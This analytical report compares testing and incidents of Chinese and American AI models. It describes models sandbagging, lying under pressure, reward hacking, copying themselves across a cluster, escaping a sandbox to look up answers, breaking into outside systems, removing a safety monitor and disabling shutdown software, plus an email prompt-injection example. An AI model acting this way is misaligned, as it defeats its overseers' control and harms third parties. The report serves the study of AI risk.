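The second edition, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covered 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and finished testing on 31 January 2026. It gives a more detailed comparison of hacking skill. The researchers told agents to break into computers with known flaws, in 32 challenges of four kinds. Seventeen challenges involved one flaw on one machine. Seven involved several machines, often with healthy ones among the vulnerable ones, so that the agent had to work out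 which to attack. In five, the agent had to use one machine to reach the next, and in three a firewall protected the target. Each model had five attempts at each challenge, and the overall score was a weighted average:

overall score = 0.2 × single + 0.3 × several + 0.3 × chained + 0.2 × defended

| Model | Single flaw | Several machines | Chained | Defended | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
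| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
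| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The two best models were American, but three Chinese models finished ahead of Google's. The top two models' lead may also be smaller than it looks, because the paper is inconsistent about the defended targets. Its results list one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1, but its text says that no model succeeded against any defended target. Without that success, GPT-5.2's overall score falls to 0.213, slightly above Qwen3-Max's 0.190.

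In the January results, no model from either country completed the hardest attack, which linked three flaws across two networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine but got no further. Less than six months later, OpenAI's agents had gained access to Hugging Face's production systems. The January results are therefore weak evidence of what later Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, can do.

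The test probably also understates what the models could do at the time, because Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after 80 steps on the single-flaw challenges and 150 on the others. By contrast, the agents that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had very large amounts of inference compute.

Chinese models were closer to American ones at persuasion. The second edition reports an experiment in which several models tried to change the opinions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1 produced an average shift of 4.13 points on the researchers' scale, against 4.42 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.65 for GPT-4o. A model's ability to persuade a small language model may be a poor guide to its ability to persuade people, though, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

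Concordia AI tracks how the risks change over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers worldwide and four kinds of risk: cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, the newsletter reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

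Those trends cover American and Chinese developers together, so they are not evidence that Chinese models in particular have become more dangerous. Concordia had also launched a new version of its monitoring platform on 19 July, and a new method can change an index even if the models stay the same. The May finding still gives some reason to doubt that developers will solve the loss-of-control problem as a by-product of making models refuse harmful requests.

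### How well the safeguards hold

Chinese evaluators have been fairly critical of their own country's safeguards. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. It rated one controllable, three low-risk, nine medium-risk and two high-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, possibly in the same tests, found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. The ratings cover only Chinese models, so they do not show whether American ones would have done better.

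American testing suggests that agents built on DeepSeek's models are more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions from someone other than the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise some emails, one of which tells it to send the user's passwords to someone else. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions in a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which is cited by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The evaluation predates DeepSeek's V4 model.

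A ratio of 12 could mean that DeepSeek's agents obey such instructions 12 per cent of the time and American agents 1 per cent, or that the rates are 60 per cent and 5 per cent, which would be far more dangerous. CNAS (2026) concludes that people should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, and not just by how far they trail American ones. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to let one of these agents read their email, because a hijacked agent can do harm with ordinary skills.

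This weakness varies widely among Chinese models. Liu and colleagues attacked four of them with hidden instructions like those circulating on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The attacks succeeded 53 per cent of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, 37 per cent against its larger Qwen3-235B and 23 per cent against DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 3 per cent against MiniMax-M2.1. The researchers then gave each agent standing instructions that a MiniMax agent had revised for itself after using Moltbook. All four became harder to attack, and the rate for Qwen3-32B fell to 33 per cent. Evidently, a Chinese developer can build a model that resists these attacks without first making it more capable.

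FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) also found the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro brittle.

American and British models are not safe from determined attackers either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But some systems take much more effort to jailbreak than others. The time that experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. A safeguard that takes an expert many hours to break will still stop most people, so some safeguards are more useful than others even though all of them eventually fail.

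*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they train it further on harmless data. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes open models and has an interest in their reputation. It nevertheless says that developers of open models should set stricter limits before release, because they cannot monitor what people do with the models afterwards. It also argues that the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, since running and retraining these models takes a lot of compute.

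The framework leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This does not mean that open models are free of the problem.

### Lying and cutting corners

Tests of how models tend to behave generally find the same faults in Chinese and American models. In the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 study, researchers asked a model a neutral question to establish its baseline answer, put it in a situation that rewarded a false answer, and then checked whether it would admit to having been dishonest. About 83 per cent of the models gave in to the pressure. Larger and more capable models were not reliably more honest, and results differed considerably between model families.

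This is evidence against waiting for models to become more capable before looking for dishonesty. It does not show that a model would lie to its developer during a real investigation, because the researchers deliberately created the pressure.

The laboratory also tested whether models could hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly. Models that were better at following instructions were also better at this. But the researchers had told the models what score to aim for, so the test measured whether they could underperform on purpose, not whether they would do so unprompted. The ability is still a concern for evaluators, because a model that can fake a low score could make a dangerous-capability test worthless.

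Liu and colleagues studied how a model might become dishonest by accident. They trained four open models, three Chinese and one from Google, on a mixture of good examples and wrong medical answers. Even when the wrong answers made up 1 per cent of the mixture, all four models became more dishonest on unrelated questions. The effect was about 30 per cent for Qwen3-235B and 24 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Cleaner data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A developer could therefore make a model less honest without intending to, and would not discover this from a test of mathematics or programming.

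The team found something similar in agents that remember their earlier tasks. Most of the models they tested used their own records to learn shortcuts that improved their scores at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. Reminding the agents to be safe helped only superficially. Again, the behaviour did not require the ability to break into a company's systems.

### Copying themselves

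In December 2024, before most of these results appeared, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could create working copies of themselves. The team said this crossed a red line, and the finding drew attention to Chinese safety research.

The claim went further than the experiment, which showed only that one Chinese model and one American model could copy themselves under favourable conditions. The researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them tools for operating a computer that already held their files. A short script could do the same copying and start the program. To spread in the real world, a model would also have to obtain its weights, find and pay for (or steal) enough computing power, and avoid being switched off.

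The Shanghai laboratory later tried a more demanding test, which Liu and colleagues describe. Each model ran as a service on a cluster of computers, with instructions to keep the service available. An automatic process then kept shutting copies down. A model could start more copies within the same service, but the process would shut those down too. To escape, it had to set up a new, separate service. These are some of the results, as percentages of attempts:

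| Model | Started at least one copy | Escaped to a new service | Ran more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B (without reasoning) | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 20 | 60 |
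| o4-mini | 100 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek-V3 escaped more often than every other model in the experiment except Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Qwen model from the Fudan experiment usually started extra copies but never identified the need for a new service.

"Escape" is too strong a word for this. The models had permission to manage the cluster and were told to take appropriate measures, and a human administrator might well have done the same. They did not copy themselves to anyone else's computer. The last column is closer to a measure of propensity, because running far more copies than the job requires takes resources from other services. In an earlier version of the experiment, which only asked the models to handle changing demand, some highly capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability did not.

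Although the second edition appeared in 2026, the models in this experiment date from mid-2025 or earlier. Skills that self-replication would draw on have improved since the first of these models appeared. AISI reports that the best models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. These tasks measure how well a model works independently, and a model could get much better at them without any inclination to copy itself.

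### What Chinese developers saw for themselves

Evidence from a developer's own training runs is in some ways better than evidence from a laboratory test, because nobody has set up the situation to produce bad behaviour. The clearest Chinese example is DeepSeek's account of its agents looking for leaked answers.

That is a propensity, and it resembles what OpenAI found in its own agents before the Hugging Face break-in. DeepSeek later reported that its agents frequently attempt reward hacking, so the behaviour was not limited to one run.

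DeepSeek's engineers were sensible to treat their agents as untrustworthy, because a developer that assumes its agents will misbehave is better prepared to catch them than one that waits to see whether they do.

DeepSeek may know more about its models' frontier risks than it has published. Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the company has tested for them internally.

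A team linked to Alibaba has reportedly described unauthorised actions by ROME, an agent it was training. This account remains unconfirmed. If it is accurate, a second Chinese group, after DeepSeek, has seen an agent exceed its authority in training, and this case could be more serious.

### The Kimi K3 finding

In August 2026, during a cybersecurity test that was meant to keep it offline, Kimi K3 reached the internet and looked up the answers, but it did not attack anyone.

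Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing Kimi K3 when the model escaped its test environment, but news reports disagree about who ran the test. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* and Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, all name the company. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says that Kimi K3 bypassed "a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox", which sounds as if the British government ran the test. The confusion arose because Frontier Security built the environment with Inspect, a free set of tools that the British institute publishes.

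Frontier Security blamed the opening on a gap in the default sandbox. The institute called the company's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, according to 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), and said that users have to configure the tools for their own purposes. The dispute affects how much blame the testers deserve, but either way the model found an opening and used it to cheat.

Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, said the episode showed that Kimi K3 lacks safeguards that other advanced models usually have, but one test of one model cannot establish that. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also escaped their test environments in the previous few months, and some did far more once out. Supporting Singer's comparison would require putting several models in the same faulty sandbox and counting how many exploited it, much as Anthropic did with Claude models in its Siren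 test.

Singer's better point is that he tested Kimi K3 as Moonshot had released it to the public, whereas the American models were either unreleased or had reduced safeguards. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of how the product might behave in ordinary use. A company that gives Kimi K3 a difficult task and a badly configured network could see the same behaviour.

### Whether any of this is as serious as the American incidents

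None of the confirmed Chinese cases is as serious as the Hugging Face break-in or the intrusions Anthropic found in its records, in which agents entered the real systems of organisations unconnected to the tests. DeepSeek's agents damaged only the company's own system, and Kimi K3 read material that was already public. The Tencent agents that tried to extract data from Alibaba's map service may not have been running on Chinese models.

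Some milder American incidents, however, are comparable to Chinese ones. Kimi K3 did much the same thing as the OpenAI model whose unauthorised internet access led to the September pause. The main difference is that OpenAI could stop its model, while Moonshot could not because it had already released Kimi K3 for anyone to download.

Capability probably explains part of the remaining difference. In July Kimi K3 got only about halfway through the simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models got most of the way. A model that gets stuck halfway is less likely to end up in someone else's production systems, whatever its tendencies. This gives Xu's claim reasonable support. Its most defensible version is that Chinese models released by the summer of 2026 were not yet good enough at hacking to cause an incident like the one at Hugging Face without help.

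Many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but published tests of Chinese models typically give one agent a few attempts at a task and stop it after a fixed amount of work. Such tests would miss anything that emerges only when many agents can exchange messages. Outsiders also have no results for unreleased Chinese models.

The case is much weaker for propensities and safeguards, which Chinese groups have studied without needing the compute of an American laboratory. Chinese researchers have measured dishonesty in Chinese models since at least 2025, DeepSeek has observed its agents cheating, and MiniMax's results suggest that at least some of the weakness in other Chinese agents is avoidable.

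## What a large compute budget lets a laboratory observe

A large compute budget can help a laboratory notice dangerous behaviour by letting it train more capable models, run them for longer in tests, repeat those tests more often, and use new models internally before outsiders can get them. Eric Xu's remark could mean that some risks already exist in Chinese models but Chinese developers cannot afford to find them. This is plausible for very rare behaviour and for behaviour that appears only when hundreds of agents work together, but looking for more common kinds costs only a few thousand dollars.

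### Stronger models and longer tests

Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, and a laboratory can observe an ability only in a model that has it. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Better methods probably account for part of the improvement, so it is not a clean measure of the effect of training compute. But a developer whose model can't get past the second step can't use it to study how a model would carry out the later ones.

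A larger inference budget reveals more of what a given model can do. In the same study, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent, without requiring any particular skill from the person running the model. Results were still improving at the highest limit.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports a similar pattern on other tests. About 8 per cent of the institute's shorter hacking tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about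 14 hours with 50 million.

AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. Extra compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because an agent can't easily check medical advice the way it can check whether an attack works.

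Tests with small budgets also understate progress, because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones do. AISI's estimate of the rate of progress in hacking over the past year was about 60 per cent higher with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A Chinese developer that tests with small budgets could therefore underestimate both how capable its models are and how fast they are improving.

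Any company that trains frontier models can afford a single long attempt, although MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's remark that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports that the best Opus 4.6 run on the 32-step attack used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. At that price, an attempt with 2.5 million tokens costs $2 and one with 50 million costs $40. Anthropic's Mythos cost five times as much per token, so the longer attempt would cost $200.

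Testers sometimes set low limits for reasons other than saving money. AISI capped its own hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate the length of the tasks they could manage.

### How many runs it takes to see rare behaviour

Expense becomes a serious obstacle when a model misbehaves so rarely that testers need thousands of attempts to catch it. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass without incident is (1 − p)^n, so:

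chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In a test by AISI in August 2026, 10 of 122 runs (8.2 per cent) included unauthorised actions. At that rate, 50 runs would show at least one case about 99 per cent of the time. Ten cases is a small number to base a rate on, but even if the true rate were 4.5 per cent, 50 runs would show at least one case about 90 per cent of the time. A Chinese developer may lack the access to frontier models that AISI had, but the calculation would be the same for a Chinese model that misbehaved as often.

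The intrusions that Anthropic found in its records in July were much rarer, occurring in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case at these two rates and at one in 10,000, with the cost if each run used 100 million tokens at Bowley's price.

| Number of runs | AISI's rate (8.2% of runs) | One run in 10,000 | Anthropic's rate (one in 23,500) | Cost at $80 a run |
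|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.2% | $4,000 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 4% | $80,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 35% | $800,000 |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 72% | $2.4 million |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | $8 million |

A developer that saw no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs could be 95 per cent confident only that its model misbehaved in fewer than about three runs in 1,000. If customers then ran the model a million times a day, that rate would allow up to about 3,000 cases daily.

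The idea that only rich laboratories can detect some risks is partly right. A startup might do 1,000 long runs before a release and would probably miss a behaviour as rare as the one Anthropic found. A company the size of Alibaba could afford 30,000 runs, which would cost about twice what OpenAI spent on computing to find and repair flaws in Linux. Anthropic's rate is also an average over very different tests. A model can only break into a real company if the test environment has a route to the internet, so the rate among runs with such a route was probably higher.

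The formula assumes that somebody recognises every case. If monitoring catches only a fraction d of them, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^n. A laboratory that does 100,000 runs but catches one case in 100 then has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing a one-in-10,000 behaviour, as does a laboratory that does 1,000 runs and catches every case. OpenAI was slow to understand its agents in the early summer, but a lack of runs was not the cause.

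A developer can also make rare behaviour more common by creating the conditions for it, as Anthropic did in its Siren test. At Mythos 5's rate of 25.8 per cent, a developer running ten scenarios would see at least one case 95 per cent of the time. Such a test can show that a model has the propensity, but not how often it will act on it in ordinary use.

A developer can also learn from its customers' runs if it keeps records and someone looks at them. A popular agent may do more work for customers in a day than its developer could pay for in a year of testing. Moonshot gets no such records from people who download Kimi K3 and run it on their own machines.

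The strongest case for needing a huge budget is behaviour that involves many agents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents exchanged messages, so they were closer to one large run than to 700 independent ones. At $80 an agent, repeating such a run once would cost $56,000. If groups of that size caused trouble one time in 1,000, a laboratory would need to run about 3,000 groups for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, which would cost $168 million.

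The figure of one in 1,000 is invented and may be much too low. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May, which suggests the behaviour was fairly common. If so, a Chinese laboratory could see something similar by running a few large groups of agents and reading their messages to each other.

### What laboratories see before release

Internal deployment lets a laboratory watch a model do long, real tasks with real permissions, often before outsiders know the model exists. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor in October was doing this kind of work. An evaluator could not have seen that behaviour in a test environment without such a monitor.

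A laboratory can use a model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Little is public about the scale of internal use. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and hundreds of agents could work on a single evaluation at OpenAI. Neither company has said how many agents it runs on an ordinary day.

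The companies' accounts of their own pace are equally hard to check. The Free Press Journal reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman later said they had slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman said this had hurt his company competitively. A Chinese developer can't tell from the released models whether these claims are true.

A laboratory can learn from its own models without an American-sized compute budget. DeepSeek watched its agents in training and discovered that they cheat. But a company that is short of chips has to choose between running agents for its staff and serving its customers, so it will probably see fewer agents, each working for a shorter time. If its models are also less capable, some of what OpenAI saw in 2026 will not occur.

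### Learning from other people's compute

Developers without that compute can read what others found. When an American laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what happened. An engineer in Beijing can read it the same day. But the laboratory publishes the card only after using the model internally for a time, and it has no reason to write one for a model it does not release. Outsiders might never have heard about the model behind OpenAI's agents if those agents had not broken into another company.

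Incident reports can cover unreleased models, but they tend to come late and leave out much of the cause. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gong Ke, who wants the pace of AI development to depend on evidence, called for mandatory incident reporting. That would help with incidents that a company would rather keep quiet, but not with those it hasn't noticed, such as the intrusion that Anthropic missed in July.

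Outside evaluators can test a model without relying on the developer's account of it. AISI says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and much of what it has learned about testing is freely available. For example, a Chinese developer can read that a limit of 2.5 million tokens is too low and raise its own.

The American equivalent is a less reliable source. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluate their advanced models. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI still published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, so the pause either ended quickly or did not cover Chinese models. If it covered only American models, Chinese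 developers lost the reports that would have been most useful for anticipating what is coming.

Other government tests are secret from the start. The June order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, so that officials can measure the models' hacking ability against a classified standard. Since April 2024, the US Department of Energy has also been testing in a Top Secret environment whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear weapons. Some of the resulting methods for blocking dangerous requests reach other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American companies, but Chinese developers do not receive the test results.

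Small experiments are the cheapest way for Chinese researchers to find things out for themselves. Liu and colleagues found, without a frontier training run, that a few wrong medical answers can make a model less honest, but such an experiment can't establish that a much larger model would react the same way. AISI lists as an open question whether cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test, so progress isn't smooth enough to extrapolate with much confidence.

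### What Chinese readers get of Western safety writing

Western warnings reach a large Chinese audience. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines more than 60 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Two of the essays probably had more than a million Chinese readers each: Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" and "AI 2027", by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. About 85 per cent of the sources described the arguments without taking a side. Some of the best summaries came from WeChat accounts that specialise in AI and have millions of followers.

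Writers often left out the parts about China. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. For Amodei's essay the figure was 18 per cent. A financial news service published a nearly complete translation of it without the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, and a headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The original essays are freely available in China and some sources did discuss these passages, so individual writers and editors, rather than the state, probably made the cuts, according to AI Frontiers.

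The arguments about losing control of AI are mostly intact in the Chinese version, and a developer needs those most. But someone who had read only that version would be poorly prepared for Amodei's call in September for tighter chip controls, and might conclude that he had only then turned his attention to China.

Essays like these can persuade an engineer that a danger is worth looking for, but they contain little to help find it. AI Frontiers did not examine how widely system cards and technical reports circulate, and it published its survey in May, before the summer's incidents.

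### The US-China incident channel

The two governments have also set out to warn each other directly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council announced both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The main difference is that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI". On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

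The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year both affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the choice of participants, who were diplomats and security officials without the technical capacity to assess frontier models.

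Governments would have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July break-in would have fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents to them.

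The channel may be most useful for preventing misunderstandings. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would need a way to assure Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could help in such a case. A call would calm a crisis, but DeepSeek wouldn't learn from it how to find the same behaviour in its own agents.

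The dialogue could do more for developers. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Testing methods are the most useful thing to share with a laboratory that has little compute, because they take far less compute to copy than to discover. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

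There had been little progress by December. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed at least minimal limits would be valuable. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

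Bessent said that the two presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the same week the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The restriction also leaves those companies with less compute for testing.

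The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. But in early December, The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, still described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

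Even with a working channel, a warning might not reach the people who need it. Asia Society points out that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, while CAISI has the expertise but cannot block a release. An American warning could reach a Chinese official who cannot judge it and has no established way to pass it on to Moonshot or Z.ai. Governments are also limited to passing on what their companies have noticed.

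## How much Chinese developers test for and report

Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results than OpenAI and Anthropic, and very few on biological weapons or loss of control. Some run tests they don't publish, so the gap in testing is probably smaller than the gap in disclosure. Both gaps matter for judging whether Chinese developers see less danger than American ones because they test for it less.

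### What the companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The firm counted tests of toxicity and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had tested a model. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

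The last finding is the most useful. Many of the 857 models were probably small or specialised, and nobody would expect them to help with a biological weapon. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from tests of dangerous capabilities for major models.

Tencent has since come closer to doing the same. When Tencent (2026) released its Hy4 model on 4 November, it promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. Both appeared on 20 November, according to ITHome's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, and the card included results on cyber and biological safety. Tencent had trained Hy4 on defensive material, such as how to repair software flaws, and removed material on exploiting them. Two of its own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, then audited the model and found no obvious offensive risk. Tencent also said Hy4's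 biological ability was well below the company's own high-risk threshold, as An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* reports.

The card came 16 days after the launch but in time for the release of the weights, which Tencent cannot undo. However, Tencent set the threshold and employs the auditors, and ITHome does not mention any loss-of-control results. Tencent also has a commercial reason to find little offensive ability. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all released models with reduced hacking skills since the government began signalling such restrictions.

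Chinese companies publish more about how their agents misbehave in training. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, reviews their technical papers. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek describe agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but doesn't mention that the model tends to look for answers online, which an American startup found in August. In late September, Alibaba published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, and Qwen3.8 also tried.

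Alibaba's comparison tested propensity and produced an unflattering result for its own product. Most of the other disclosures are only remarks by engineers about problems they happened to notice while building a model. They don't show what the engineers looked for and didn't find.

| Developer | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Disclosures about agents | Published risk framework |
|---|---|---|---|
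| Anthropic | Published for major models | Tests for scheming; incident reports | Yes, with mostly qualitative thresholds |
| OpenAI | Published for major models | Incident reports | Yes, with thresholds that are hard to measure |
| Tencent | Cyber and biological results for Hy4 | Unintended web browsing by its testing agents | Has its own threshold for biological risk |
| Z.ai | Security review of GLM-5.3 before its open release | Agents seeking answers outside tests | None for the company; co-wrote one for open models |
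| Alibaba | No full set published | Comparison of attempts to leave a sandbox | None |
| DeepSeek | No full set published | Agents cheating and evading restrictions | None |
| Moonshot | No full set published | Crashes during training | Not covered by the AI Safety Index |

Colville found no account in the Chinese papers of an agent escaping a properly secured sandbox, but that may be because no agent has escaped one.

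OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders test some of their models before release. Outsiders more often test Chinese models after release, without the developer's help. In October the Beijing company Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the public interface open to any paying customer. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly assessing a Chinese model. In 39 per cent of tests, the model responded to a warning of imminent shutdown by disabling the software meant to shut it down. It did so in only 2 per cent of tests when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

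Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open weights make this kind of scrutiny easier, but the developer learns the results too late to withhold the weights.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

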